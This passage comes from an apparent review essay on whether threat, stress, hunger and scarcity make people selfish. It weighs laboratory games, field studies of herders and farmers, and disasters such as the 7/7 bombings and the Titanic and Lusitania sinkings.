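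The second experiment had half as many participants, and its instructions may have hidden an effect. Vieira and Olsson told people that they could help only a set number of times in each part of the session and should try to balance helping with refusing. The limit was not real, but participants who believed in it may have been rationing their help instead of reacting to the danger. The two experiments also differed in who helped. People with more empathic concern were more likely to help under imminent threat in 2020, but they helped less often overall in 2022. People did not abandon the other person as the shock came closer in either experiment.

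### How fear might support care

Vieira and Olsson used the scans to study whether people help because they see someone's distress or because they feel threatened themselves. After the scan, participants rated how distressed the other person looked in each clip and how threatened they had felt by each signal on the screen. The researchers then checked whether trials with similar ratings had also produced similar patterns of brain activity. In people who helped more, activity in the left amygdala and left insula, both involved in defence against danger, followed their own sense of threat more closely. How closely activity followed the other person's distress did not predict helping.

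To explain this, Vieira and Olsson suggest that the brain mechanisms animals use to defend themselves also help them care for others. They cite studies in which rats helped each other less after receiving anti-anxiety drugs, and in which mice bred for low anxiety cared poorly for their young. In rodents, the hormone oxytocin acts on part of the amygdala to switch an animal from freezing to fighting or fleeing, and it also triggers care of offspring. *The convergence between defence and care in mammals* (2024) extends this idea by proposing that evolution repurposed self-defence mechanisms to protect others. A mother who felt no alarm at a predator would be slow to defend her young from it.

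If this is right, fear for oneself and concern for others need not compete for control of behaviour, as they would in a strict hierarchy of needs. The human evidence is still thin. A correlation among 49 people can't show that feeling threatened made them help. Participants refused to help so rarely that Vieira and Olsson had to combine refusals with safe trials, in which nobody needed help, for one of the main analyses. When they compared helping and refusing directly in the 28 people who had refused often enough, insula activity was again higher before decisions to help, but only when two shocks were coming and people decided early.

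### Sharing money under threat

In the shock experiments, helping someone meant risking pain. Lojowska, Gross and De Dreu (2022), in *Anticipatory threat mitigates the breakdown of group cooperation*, separated the fear from the cost of helping. They put 105 people into groups of three to play a public-goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot. In every round each player received 10 units of money, worth 0.80 euros each. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and shared it equally, so each unit contributed gave half a unit to every player, including the contributor. All three ended up with 15 units if everyone contributed everything, but each player always earned more by contributing nothing.

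In the threat rounds, all three players might receive an unpleasant shock at the same moment. In one set of comparison rounds they might feel a harmless tingle, and in another they felt nothing. Their contributions did not affect the shocks, so selfish players had no more reason to cooperate under threat than without it. If fear alone makes people care less about others, contributions should have fallen in the threat rounds.

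In games like this, people usually contribute less as the rounds go by, but Lojowska and colleagues found that the decline was slower under threat. The odds that a player contributed nothing were 44 per cent lower under threat than in the safe rounds, and 35 per cent lower than in the rounds with a harmless tingle. Because the shocks changed neither the cost nor the benefit of contributing, this is fairly direct evidence against the idea that fear by itself reduces concern for others.

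The effect appeared in the first ten rounds of each condition but not in the second ten. Players may have grown used to the shocks, since their hearts slowed under threat only in the first ten rounds. This slowing is a sign of the alert freezing that people share with other animals. Players may also have learned by then how far to trust the other two. Everyone in a group faced the same danger, which may have drawn them closer, so the experiment cannot show how people under threat would treat someone who was safe.

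### Fight-or-flight and tend-and-befriend

What the body prepares for in danger depends partly on what the person can do. In *When Threat Is Near, Get Out of Here*, participants froze attentively when they could not control an approaching threat, and got ready to act when they could avoid it. The familiar fight-or-flight account describes a faster heartbeat and muscles prepared for attack or escape, a state in which someone might well think only of getting away.

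In 2000, Shelley Taylor and colleagues proposed a different account, tend-and-befriend, mainly to describe how women respond to stress. It holds that stressed people look after their children and seek support from others. *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour* suggests that stress might make people more generous because they want this support. It also suggests that stress might make them less generous because they focus more on themselves or respond differently to rewards. Fight-or-flight and tend-and-befriend can occur together, as when a parent runs from a fire carrying a child. A person who befriends others for protection may also have a selfish motive for being kind.

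To test the effects of stress, researchers typically have people give a speech to unsmiling judges or hold a hand in ice water, and then ask them to share money. Individual studies have found that stress increases generosity, reduces it, or has no effect. Nitschke, Forbes and Lamm (2022) combined the results in *Does stress make us more—or less—prosocial?* and concluded that there is no clear answer yet.

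Nitschke and colleagues analysed 23 studies with 2,197 participants and 77 separate effects. They reported the result as a standardised mean difference, the gap between the stressed and unstressed groups divided by the usual spread between people. The difference was −0.06 for generosity and other prosocial behaviour. If generosity is normally distributed, the average stressed person was about as generous as an unstressed person at the 48th percentile. For costly punishment, in which people give up money to punish unfairness, the difference was −0.11. Neither difference was reliable.

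The estimate of −0.06 would have a margin of sampling error of about 0.08 either way if all the participants had contributed to it in two equal groups and every study had measured the same effect. The real margin is probably wider, because the studies varied in what they measured. Even so, ordinary laboratory stress seems unlikely to have a large average effect.

Results differed according to whether the money went to a person or a charity and how complicated the decision was. The type of stressor, the delay before the game and the participants' gender did not explain the differences. The lack of a gender difference is some evidence against tend-and-befriend as an account of women in particular.

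Stress might have more effect on helping that takes effort. In *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour*, people under stress were less willing than unstressed people to exert effort for someone else. Helping in an emergency often means lifting and carrying, which is more like exerting effort in this study than like sharing money. Editors at the journal eLife called the paper's evidence generally solid but were concerned about confounding and a biased sample.

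A later meta-analysis by Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, found that stress did not change how people choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. This is evidence against the idea that stress undermines cooperation in repeated games by making people impatient. The finding leaves the repeated-game argument intact, because that argument depends on the risk of death, and people who give a stressful speech in an experiment still expect to survive.

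### From a lost bonus to a lost life

Participants in these experiments knew they could not die. Players could lose at most 4 euros in an emergency round of the help-or-escape game, and Lojowska and colleagues adjusted their shocks to be unpleasant but not painful. Researchers can make a laboratory emergency more vivid without raising the stakes much. *Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment*, for example, added dim light and flashing red lights to a time limit and the risk of losing money.

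These experiments can show whether mild fear or hurry changes how people trade their own interests against other people's, but not what people will do when helping might kill them. A player who gives up 43 per cent of her chance of keeping 4 euros might not risk her life at all. Moussaïd and Trauernicht cite some evidence that the size of the sacrifice matters. In a virtual evacuation, many participants helped others, but fewer did so when helping required a greater sacrifice.

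Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are you more risk-seeking when helping others?*, varied the cost much more by using imaginary dilemmas. In one, the participant is on the way to an important exam when a car hits a stranger, who needs to get to hospital. Stopping to help carries either a 5 or a 95 per cent chance of missing the exam. The 88 students who took part chose to help in this proportion of cases:

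| Personal risk | Stranger's need is urgent | Stranger's need is less urgent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of loss | 81% | 66% |
| 95% chance of loss | 41% | 70% |

Urgency increased helping when the sacrifice was small and reduced it when the sacrifice was large. But the urgent need was the stranger's, and the participants were in no danger themselves. The urgent and less urgent stories also involved different losses for the participant. In one of the less urgent stories, the participant is a village official who might delay the repair of a well and be blamed by the villagers, which many students would probably mind less than missing an exam. The dilemmas were imaginary, so participants gave up nothing by choosing to help.

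*Acute anxiety during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed people at four weekly intervals as cases and deaths rose. People who reported more acute anxiety also reported doing more for others. This goes against the claim that threat makes people selfish, but it is a correlation between self-reports. People who care a great deal about others may have been more anxious because they had more people to worry about.

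### People who were generous already

An average effect near zero, like the one Nitschke and colleagues found, could mean that stress hardly affects anyone, or that it makes some people more generous and others less so. Lojowska and colleagues measured social value orientation before their game, which is a better order than in the Berlin experiment. People who were more prosocial to begin with contributed more in every condition, and the difference was larger under threat than in the safe rounds. Lojowska and colleagues call this result exploratory, and the overall test for it narrowly missed statistical significance. In the effort experiment, stress reduced helping most among people who were already more selfish.

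These results are consistent with Moussaïd and Trauernicht's claim that emergencies amplify existing tendencies, though each is weak. If the claim is right, the average effect of threat depends on who takes part, so nobody could predict from the threat alone whether a group would become more selfish. Three quarters of the Berlin players were prosocial, and a group with more individualists might have become less generous on average.

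People's dispositions also made much more difference than the emergency did. In the help-or-escape game, prosocial players helped about 2.3 more people than individualists did, with or without an emergency, while the emergency reduced the number of people helped by about 0.6 in both groups. Prosocial players escaping the explosion helped nearly twice as many people as individualists who had plenty of time to catch a train.

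## Experiments with hunger and shortage

Experiments on shortage test the selfishness claim more directly than experiments on fear, because a person who is short of food or money can often end the shortage by taking somebody else's, while a person who fears an electric shock cannot avoid it by stealing. But researchers use "scarcity" for several conditions. Some have people think about things they lack, some have them skip breakfast, and some put them below a level of resources at which they start to lose heavily. These conditions don't always occur together, since a tenant who is short of the rent may be well fed and a banker with a large income may feel poor.

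### A game with a desperation threshold

In *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, Radkani, Holton and colleagues (2023) tested De Courson and Nettle's model of desperation on people. De Courson and Nettle were among the co-authors. The team recruited 1,182 British and American adults online for four studies and analysed the choices of 1,000, excluding players who dropped out early and, in the later studies, some who misunderstood the rules.

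Participants played in sets of eight. In each round a computer split the set at random into two groups of four, and every player chose to cooperate, steal or work alone. In the first two studies the payoffs were:

| Action and result | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Cooperate, nobody steals | +5 |
| Cooperate, somebody steals successfully | −5 |
| Steal and succeed (one chance in two) | +20 |
| Steal and fail (one chance in two) | −40 |
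| Work alone | 0 |

Cooperation and theft both needed at least one other player who cooperated. Stealing lost the thief 10 points on average, so a player who wanted only to collect points should never have stolen.

The threshold changed this calculation. Everyone in the first study began with 100 points, worth 2 pence each at the end, and lost 50 pence for every round spent below the threshold of 100. Four such rounds would wipe out the starting £2. Earnings from the game could not fall below zero, so a player who had been below the threshold for several rounds had little left to lose. Players never saw one another's totals and did not know exactly how many rounds they would play.

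In study 1, the odds of stealing were 2.63 times as high when players were below the threshold as when they were above it (95 per cent interval 1.37 to 4.96). For example, if players stole one time in five when above the threshold, they would steal about two times in five when below it.

The threshold may not have caused the extra stealing. Everyone began with 100 points, so players below the threshold had also lost points, and people tend to take more risks after a loss. Some had fallen below 100 because they had tried to steal and failed, so they may have been players who liked stealing anyway. Others had been stolen from and may have wanted revenge.

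Radkani and colleagues dealt with this in the next three studies by removing the threshold for some of the players. These players could still lose points, fail at theft and resent thieves, but they paid no penalty for having a low total. The table shows how much higher the odds of stealing were below the critical number of points than above it:

| Study | With a threshold | Without a threshold |
|---|---|---|
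| 1 (84 people) | 2.63 | Not tested |
| 2 (160 people) | 3.77 | 1.72 |
| 3 (183 people) | 3.33 | 1.01 |
| 4 (573 people) | 2.75 | 1.32 |

The evidence from study 2 was weak. The difference between its two conditions could have been due to chance, and it came at least as much from players above the threshold stealing less as from players below it stealing more. Stealing less would make sense for a selfish player with 105 points, who had much more to lose if a failed theft brought penalties as well as a loss of points. Study 3 gave clearer results and a different pattern. Players below the critical number stole more if it was a threshold, and players above it stole about as often either way.

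### Was theft the only way out?

In De Courson and Nettle's model, cooperation earns so little that a desperate agent needs many steps to recover. The game gave players a much better way to recover without stealing. In studies 3 and 4, the threshold was 200 points, each point was worth 1 cent, and each round below the threshold cost a player 20 cents. A successful theft gained 10 points, and a failed one usually lost 15.

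A player on 190 points who cooperated successfully would move to 195 and then 200, so only one more round would end below the threshold. A successful theft would bring the player to 200 at once. A failed theft would leave the player on 175, and five rounds would end below the threshold even if all later cooperation worked. Theft led to an average of two and a half rounds below the threshold, compared with one for cooperation, so a player with reliable partners would have done better to cooperate.

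Some of the extra stealing must then have come from distrust or from a preference for gambling when facing a loss. Radkani and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Mishra and Lalumière in which people chose riskier options when a safe one was unlikely to give them the minimum they needed. Nobody else could lose from those choices. In Radkani's game, theft was the only large gamble, so a desperate player who wanted to gamble had to steal from someone else.

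Like the agents in the model, players could not help each other. A player with 230 points could not give 10 of them to a player with 190, though this would have cost the giver 10 cents and saved the other player at least one 20-cent penalty.

Players who faced a critical shortage took more from others, which supports the claim that threat makes agents behave more selfishly. The thefts are weak evidence about motives, because the threshold made a quick gain more valuable. A player could have stolen more often while caring about the others just as much as before.

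### Harsher fines and unequal starts

In the model, desperate agents ignore the size of the punishment because it can hardly make their situation worse. Radkani and colleagues tested this in study 3 by fining some players 15 points for a failed theft and others 30. Contrary to the prediction, players below 200 points seemed to steal less under the larger fine. Their odds of stealing were about half as high (0.53), but the interval ran from 0.26 to 1.10, so the larger fine may have made no difference. The researchers also found no sign that the larger fine was a weaker deterrent for players with a threshold than for those without one.

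The game probably left players with too much to lose. A player with 190 points whose theft failed would drop to 175 under the lenient fine and 160 under the harsh one. Recovering from 160 would take three more rounds of successful cooperation and cost 60 cents in extra penalties, and most players still had enough money for that loss to matter. Radkani and colleagues point out that the harsh fine, worth 30 cents, was also larger than the penalty for a round below the threshold. A fairer test of the model would use players who had already lost nearly everything.

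Players with a threshold expected as many rounds as players without one, so expecting a short future does not explain why players defected. In a repeated game, sensitivity to fines would otherwise suggest that explanation.

Study 4 tested whether inequality increases theft. In equal sets, everyone began with 205 points. In unequal sets, players began with 180, 190, 220 or 230, so the average was the same but half the players were below the threshold of 200. Radkani and colleagues found no clear difference in stealing over the 12 rounds. Many of the poorer players had risen above the threshold by about the fourth round, which is how long it takes to get from 180 to 200 by cooperating.

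In the first four rounds alone, the odds of stealing were nearly twice as high in unequal sets (odds ratio 1.96, interval 0.98 to 3.98). The researchers had not planned to analyze these rounds separately, so this result is weaker evidence. Many people who started in trouble recovered, and the inequality that was expected to cause a lasting collapse of trust mostly disappeared.

The model's account of trust fit the earlier studies better. In study 1, players trusted each other less after rounds in which more of them had been below the threshold, and thefts accounted for about 23 per cent of this link. Players who trusted less tended to work alone, so a few desperate players could lead others to work alone even if those others were not short of anything. But in study 4, trust was no lower in the unequal sets, even during the early rounds, when theft seemed more common.

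Nobody in these games risked more than a few pounds or dollars, and the recruitment site has a higher share of graduates than the general population. Radkani and colleagues argue that if such a mild threshold makes comfortable people steal, a real one could have a stronger effect. A real threshold could plausibly make stealing more tempting, but prison, shame and knowing the victim could also deter people.

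### A missed breakfast

*Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality* (Häusser, Stahlecker and colleagues, 2019) reports four studies of actual hunger, rather than a shortage of points, with 795 people in Germany.

In the first two studies, students ate nothing after ten in the evening and came to the laboratory the next day. The researchers left some hungry and fed the others chocolate pudding in the first study and grape juice, glucose and buns in the second. Blood tests confirmed that the food had raised glucose levels in those who ate. A third study compared students' hunger during a lecture with their social value orientation. In the fourth, Häusser and colleagues approached 363 people outside a cafeteria, some before lunch and some after, and asked them to divide either €6 or ten packs of nuts with a stranger.

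| Choice | Hungry | Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to a common pot, out of €8 | €4.52 | €3.74 |
| Contribution to a common pot, out of €10 | €5.73 | €6.04 |
| Chose to cooperate in a stag hunt | 97% | 81% |
| Offer to a partner who could refuse it, out of €10 | €4.49 | €4.76 |
| Gift to a stranger, out of €6 | €2.60 | €2.67 |
| Gift to a stranger, out of ten packs of nuts | 5.19 | 5.39 |
| Volunteered for a future study without pay | 45% | 47% |

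None of these differences was statistically reliable after Häusser and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The nuts are the most informative case because a hungry person could have eaten them, yet people waiting for lunch still gave away slightly more than half.

The largest difference between Häusser's hungry students and the others was in the stag hunt, where the hungry students hunted stags more often. Ibbotson and colleagues' players also did this when their energy was low, perhaps because they were gambling. Häusser's students did not take more risks when hungry in a separate task without a partner, which is slight evidence against that explanation. With only 31 people in each group, though, the difference in the stag hunt could easily be due to chance.

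Häusser and colleagues combined the results as standardised differences, with positive numbers meaning that hungry people were less generous. The overall difference was 0.073 (95 per cent interval −0.024 to 0.169). For choices to which nobody could respond, such as a gift to a stranger, it was 0.108 (0.001 to 0.216). For games in which the outcome also depended on other players, it was −0.076, with a wide interval (−0.296 to 0.143).

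If generosity is normally distributed, a difference of 0.108 puts the average hungry person at about the 46th percentile of people who have eaten. At the upper end of the interval, the average hungry person would still be at the 41st percentile. So ordinary hunger may make people very slightly less generous when they can keep everything without consequences, but it does not turn generous people into selfish ones. The cafeteria study adds some uncertainty because people chose when to eat, and those who ate early might differ in other ways from those who ate late.

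A fifth study suggests that people overestimate how much hunger reduces generosity. Häusser and colleagues told 197 people that diners had given away an average of €2.67 after lunch, and paid them for correctly guessing the average before lunch. The average guess was €1.96, but the real figure was €2.60. Nearly four in five believed that hungry people are more selfish, and 62 per cent believed this was true of themselves. The hungry participants in the cafeteria study did report less self-control, so people may be right that hunger makes them impulsive but wrong about how much that changes the way they treat others.

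The effect of hunger may not increase steadily as people get hungrier. *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* describes an experiment in which very hungry and very full people both rejected more unfair offers than mildly hungry people did. Rejecting an offer means getting nothing, so the hungriest people gave up money because they had been treated unfairly, whereas someone who thought only about the next meal would have taken it.

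Häusser and colleagues tentatively suggest that severe hunger might not make people less generous either. Their experiments give little support to that, because the students they tested could buy lunch an hour later, while the starving volunteers in Minnesota had months of hunger ahead of them.

### Herders on poor pasture

Researchers cannot keep people hungry for long, but they can study people who are already short of food or income. *Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2014) reports an experiment with livestock herders in southern Namibia who depend on shared grazing land. Their earlier working paper, *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (2013), describes the experiment in detail.

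The herders lived in two areas with similar population densities. The land produced 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare in one area and less than 100 in the other, mainly because of differences in the soil. The 120 participants all belonged to the Nama people and shared a language and a religion. Local authorities controlled who could settle where, so it is unlikely that spiteful people had gathered in the poorer area. Drought is a serious danger there. During one severe drought in Namibia, 40 per cent of sheep, goats and other small animals died.

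In the main experiment, two anonymous players each received 10 Namibian dollars, about a quarter of a day's wage. Each could pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 of the other player's dollars. Players gained nothing by doing this, yet 40 per cent of people in the poorer area did it, compared with 23.3 per cent in the richer one. The difference was only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.04), but it remained when Prediger and colleagues accounted for each person's herd size.

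This result seems to strongly support the idea that shortage makes people treat each other worse. But it fits poorly with the claim that shortage makes them selfish, because a herder who destroys a neighbour's money also ends up with less, so herders acting in their material self-interest would have left everyone's money alone.

Greater fear of attack does not seem to explain why people destroyed more money in the poorer area. Schelling's players attack because they expect an attack, and Namibians who expected to lose money were likewise far more likely to destroy it. But the percentages in the working paper imply that about 15 of the 60 people in each area expected this, so fear was no more common in the poorer area. The areas differed in how people acted on their expectations. Among those who expected destruction, 93 per cent in the poorer area destroyed money themselves, against 69 per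 cent in the richer area. Among those who expected none, the figures were 22 and 7 per cent. Destroying the other player's money also gave no protection, since both players chose at the same time, so it was closer to revenge in advance than to self-defence. Some people may have claimed to expect an attack only to excuse their own.

The same herders also played one round of a public-goods game with the same rules as Lojowska and colleagues' game. Those in the poorer area contributed an average of 47 per cent of their money and those in the richer area 44.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

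These two games are hard to explain with a fixed level of concern for others. Suppose a herder values another person's money at a fraction *a* of her own. Paying 1 dollar to destroy 5 makes sense only if *a* is below −0.2, meaning she likes seeing the other person lose. Contributing a dollar costs her half a dollar after her own share comes back and gives the other two a dollar between them, so it makes sense only if *a* is above 0.5. Yet the people who destroyed money tended, if anything, to contribute more.

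Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when they can gain something together, and turn spiteful when they can gain nothing and might fall behind. Herders who share a pasture have reason to think both ways, because they need each other to manage the land, but grass that one family's goats eat is lost to the others. Shortage could increase their rivalry without weakening their habit of working together.

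### Before and after the harvest

When researchers compare two regions, the people may always differ in some way nobody measured. Farmers who are poor for part of every year make a better comparison, because researchers can test the same people when they are poor and when they are not.

Aksoy and Palma (2019), in *The effects of scarcity on cheating and in-group favoritism*, studied villagers in an isolated coffee-growing village in Guatemala. Palma explains in Word&Way's *It's Not for the Money. Scammers Cheat Because They're Cheaters* that the villagers go through seven lean months before a five-month harvest brings in money. He and Aksoy tested them once in the lean season and again during the harvest.

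Farmers rolled a die in private and reported the result, which determined a payment. Nobody could tell whether any one farmer had lied, but the researchers could compare the group's reports with the results expected from honest rolls. In AgriLife Today's *Cheater, cheater* (2019), Aksoy said that shortage had no significant effect on cheating when farmers reported rolls for their own benefit. She added that a study of Thai rice farmers, *Poverty negates the impact of social norms on cheating*, had reached the same conclusion.

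The evidence does not quite support Palma's conclusion that people inclined to cheat will do so whether they are rich or poor. Because the die rolls were private, an unchanged average could mean that the same people cheated both times, or that some stopped and others started. The finding counts against the claim that shortage makes people in general more dishonest for their own gain, at least when they are cheating visiting researchers who can easily afford the loss.

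Farmers favoured members of their own group over outsiders less during the shortage before the harvest than during the harvest itself. Palma believes that the villagers became more empathetic in hard times and felt the same concern for outsiders as for friends and family, according to The Swaddle's *Cheating to Make Money is Influenced By Your Personality, Not the Circumstances*. An evolutionary account most naturally predicts the opposite, that concern for others narrows under threat. Empathy is only one possible reason for the difference. The harvest visit came second, so farmers may have behaved differently because they already knew the game.

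Bartoš, in *Seasonal Scarcity and Sharing Norms*, compared the same Afghan subsistence farmers in the lean season and after the harvest. In one game, a farmer divided money with somebody who had no say. In another, an observer could punish an unfair division. Farmers shared about as much in the lean season as after the harvest, which counts against the claim that threat makes agents selfish.

The villagers did become less willing to punish people who refused to share. Civai, Elbaek and Capraro (2024), in *Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour*, read this as leniency from people who know they may need leniency too. Villagers might also feel that they can't afford to punish others when money is short. The difference matters in a long shortage. Sharing may continue if neighbours are being lenient, but if they can no longer afford to punish, the few who keep everything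 will go unpunished and others may copy them.

### Feeling short

Many experiments on scarcity use reminders of shortage rather than a real one. Researchers ask people to think about things they lack, or suggest to them that resources are running out, and then watch what they do. Caroline Roux, who has studied such reminders, gives the example of thinking there is not enough food in the refrigerator, and notes that even bankers with seven-figure incomes can experience scarcity. She and her colleagues studied the subject because earlier research had found that shortage could make people either more generous or more selfish.

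Civai and colleagues propose that feeling short of something affects thinking in two main ways. It draws attention to the missing resource, and it occupies the mind, so people rely more on habits, emotions and what they think others expect. The first effect resembles the priority claim, but neither makes people selfish by itself. People focused on money may cooperate to get it, and people who fall back on habit may be used to acting generously.

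A survey from the early COVID-19 lockdowns illustrates Civai and colleagues' point about the missing resource. People who mostly missed their freedom were less willing to cooperate in a public-goods game and to give up time outdoors so the lockdown might end sooner for everyone. People who mostly missed company were more willing to do both. Civai and colleagues argue that cooperation could restore company but not freedom. Their argument is a little strained, since a shorter lockdown would also restore freedom, and people who resent restrictions may differ from sociable people in many other ways.

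Expectations may matter in a similar way. In *Scarcity and Cooperation* (2025), researchers put people into a mindset of scarcity or abundance before a public-goods game. They also varied how much cooperation participants were led to expect or were told was right. The scarcity mindset increased cooperation only where these norms strongly favoured it.

Civai and colleagues review conflicting results on favouritism. People who feel short of money give more to local charities and less to international ones, and in most experiments scarcity makes people favour their own group more. The Guatemalan farmers and rice farmers in Thailand showed the opposite pattern. The review's explanation is that everyone in a farming village goes hungry in the same months and expects to need help, so people benefit from being kind even to those outside their own circle. In a large, mixed society, a stranger may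 never return the favour.

This agrees with the models of shared risk, in which a household helps a neighbour it may later need. But Civai and colleagues fitted the explanation to results they already knew. To test it, a researcher would have to predict which communities will become more open in a bad season and which will become less open.

It also matters whether the shortage is sudden or lasting. *Material Scarcity and Unethical Economic Behavior* (Elbaek, Mitkidis and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 studies involving 6,921 people. According to Civai and colleagues' summary, a sudden shortage, or a reminder of one, may make people more likely to cheat, while the long-term scarcity that comes with a lower social class does not. People used to being poor may have learned to manage, or may depend more on their reputations. Neither possibility explains the behavior of the herders in Namibia,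 whose shortage had lasted for decades.

Research on social class should not stand in for research on threat, because being poor for a long time is different from being in danger. It does show how easily a lack of money can look like a lack of generosity. One theory holds that poorer people are more generous because they rely on each other when things go wrong, and another that they are less generous because they have less to spare. A meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* found that people of higher social class were slightly more likely to act generously or cooperatively, as Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*. The meta-analysis's abstract, reproduced by IFP (2025), attributes the difference to deprivation and to the higher relative cost of helping for people with less. For example, a parent with £20 left for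 the week who gives £5 to a neighbour may have to skip a meal or two, while someone with £2,000 in the bank would not notice the difference.

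## Conduct in disasters

People in bombed trains and sinking ships stand to lose much more than the few euros or pounds that laboratory players risk. Their conduct is better evidence about serious threat, but it is harder to study. *Avoid All the Competitive Ones*, a study of an evacuation drill, points out that researchers cannot plan or repeat a disaster. They have to work afterwards from interviews, archives, passenger lists and, more recently, video.

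Interviewers can talk only to survivors, so they may undercount people who helped. Suppose 100 people are in a tunnel when a bomb explodes. Twenty stay to help the injured and 80 leave at once. If half of the helpers and a tenth of those who leave die, the survivors are 10 helpers and 72 others. Helpers were 20 per cent of the people in the tunnel but are only about 12 per cent of the survivors. Survivor bias can also hide selfishness, because a man who dies after being pushed off a ladder cannot report it, and the person who pushed him has little reason to volunteer for an interview.

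Archives of letters and news reports have the same gap, and journalists add another by looking for heroes and scandals. Passenger lists include the dead, but they record only who survived and not how people behaved. Cameras record everyone in view, including people who would never agree to an interview, but miss what happens out of frame.

### How rare is panic?

Systematic research on disasters began in the United States around 1950. According to *Altruism and its relationship to resilience during disaster*, the military funded university field teams to learn how civilians would behave under wartime stress, and its officials assumed that civilians would panic and turn aggressive. Charles Fritz led one of these teams at the University of Chicago, and Enrico Quarantelli, then a student there, searched its interviews for cases of panic.

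Quarantelli found few cases of panic in disasters. In a 1954 paper, he defined panic as acute fear with a loss of self-control, followed by flight that is neither social nor rational. Such flight usually involved few people and ended quickly. It was most likely when people felt powerless and alone, and thought an exit was still open but would soon close and trap them.

This definition excludes most running away. A family that leaves a burning house together is not panicking, however frightened they are. Observers can easily misjudge whether people are panicking, because they need to know what the sensible action was. *Mortality in the L'Aquila (Central Italy) Earthquake of 6 April 2009* cites researchers who judged behaviour in Japanese earthquakes to be generally maladaptive, and others who judged Californians to be controlled and rational. It also cites a warning that the best thing to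 do depends on the building. Running outside may save people if their house is about to collapse, but it may kill them if the house is sound and masonry is falling into the street.

The rarity of panic counts against the reversion claim, since people who keep their families together and wait their turn on the stairs are still following social rules. It is weaker evidence against the selfishness claim, because people can act selfishly without panicking, for example by calmly taking the last place in a lifeboat.

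After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, news media reported widespread violence and looting. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* summarises a study, based on observation, interviews and documents, which found that helping was by far the main response. Some people did take goods from shops, but "looting" covers both a burglar who steals televisions and a survivor who takes bottled water from a closed shop because there is none elsewhere. The survivor is meeting a threatened need at someone else's expense, which fits the claim that threat makes people selfish, though less well if he shares the water.

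### Strangers on a bombed train

On 7 July 2005, suicide bombers attacked three London Underground trains and a bus, killing 52 people. *The Nature of Collective Resilience* (2009), by John Drury, Chris Cocking and Stephen Reicher, examines how people behaved during the attacks. It draws on accounts from more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses, taken from news reports, published personal accounts and the researchers' own interviews. Selfish acts were rare in these accounts, and helping was much more common.

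While the survivors waited more than 15 minutes for the emergency services, they shared water, lifted one another, tied tourniquets and removed train doors. They later filed out in an orderly way. Most were strangers. Many thought they might still be killed, and some took risks to help.

Accounts like these cannot show what share of the passengers helped. If ten survivors from one carriage describe the same woman tying a tourniquet, a count of accounts would include her ten times. *The role of "zero-responders" during 7/7*, a study of the uninjured survivors who gave the first help, includes the caveat that evidence from part of one incident may not apply to others.

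Drury, Cocking and Reicher explain the helping by shared identity. People who face the same danger begin to think of themselves as "us" instead of "me", and treat the needs of others in the group more like their own. The older mass-panic account predicts that the passengers would have fought to get out. Another older explanation is that people help those they already know, which fits families in a house fire better than commuters on a train.

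To test the explanation more widely, Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009), in *Everyone for themselves?*, interviewed 21 survivors of other emergencies and compared those who had felt strongly united with the crowd to those who had not. Their results supported the idea that a shared identity increases solidarity and that the emergency itself can create that identity. An existing identity can also widen to include more people, and University of Sussex's *Effects of social identity on responses to mass emergency evacuation* describes football crowds in which the sense of unity spread from one team's supporters to everyone in danger.

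Helping could produce the shared identity rather than result from it. A passenger whose arm a stranger has just bandaged, for example, will probably feel closer to the others. Interviews years later cannot easily establish which came first. According to BPS Research Digest's *Emergencies inspire crowd cooperation, not panic* (2009), the researchers cautioned that survivors less willing to take part might have told a different story, that memory is unreliable and that some of the events were more than two decades old.

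Self-interest can explain some of this behaviour. People trapped together may need each other, as the two guards did in the models of cooperation, and a stranger who helps remove a door is useful to everyone behind it. Self-interest explains less well why people applied tourniquets, because a badly injured passenger could do little in return.

### The Titanic and the Lusitania

Shipwrecks seem to offer stronger evidence, because lifeboat places can be scarce and records of those aboard include the dead. Frey, Savage and Torgler (2011), in *Behavior under Extreme Conditions*, treat the sinking of the Titanic in 1912 as close to a natural experiment. The ship took two hours and 40 minutes to sink, and 1,501 of the 2,207 people aboard died. About 70 per cent of the women and children survived, compared with 20 per cent of the men.

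*Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* compares the Titanic's survivors by percentage rather than number because far more men than women and children were aboard. If a ship carries 800 men and 200 women, and 20 per cent of the men and 70 per cent of the women are saved, more men than women survive (160 against 140), even though the crew clearly put women first.

In an earlier paper, Frey, Savage and Torgler (2010), in *Interaction of natural survival instincts and internalized social norms*, compared the Titanic with the Lusitania, which a German submarine torpedoed in 1915. The ships were similar in size and lost similar shares of the people aboard, 68.7 and 67.3 per cent, but the Lusitania sank in 18 minutes. The researchers compared each group's survival with that of third-class passengers aged 35 or over who were travelling without children. Kluger, in *Titanic vs. Lusitania*, gives these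 differences:

| Group | Titanic | Lusitania |
|---|---|---|
| Children under 16 | +31% | −0.7% |
| Women aged 16 to 35 | +48.3% | +10.4% |
| Men aged 16 to 35 | −6.5% | +7.9% |
| First-class passengers | +43.9% | −11.5% |

Frey and colleagues attribute the difference in conduct aboard the Titanic and the Lusitania to how long each ship took to sink. They argue that in the first minutes of danger, a surge of adrenaline drives people to save themselves. The surge fades quickly, and social norms then regain their influence if the ship is still afloat. On this account, the Lusitania sank before that could happen.

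The figures for young adults fit this account badly. If everyone on the Lusitania had simply fought for a place, young men should have done better than young women because they are stronger on average, but young women did slightly better. The timing also fits poorly, since the researchers say the adrenaline response lasts only "a few minutes" and the ship took 18 to sink. Continuing danger might have prolonged the response, however. In London, strangers were already helping each other within a similar time.

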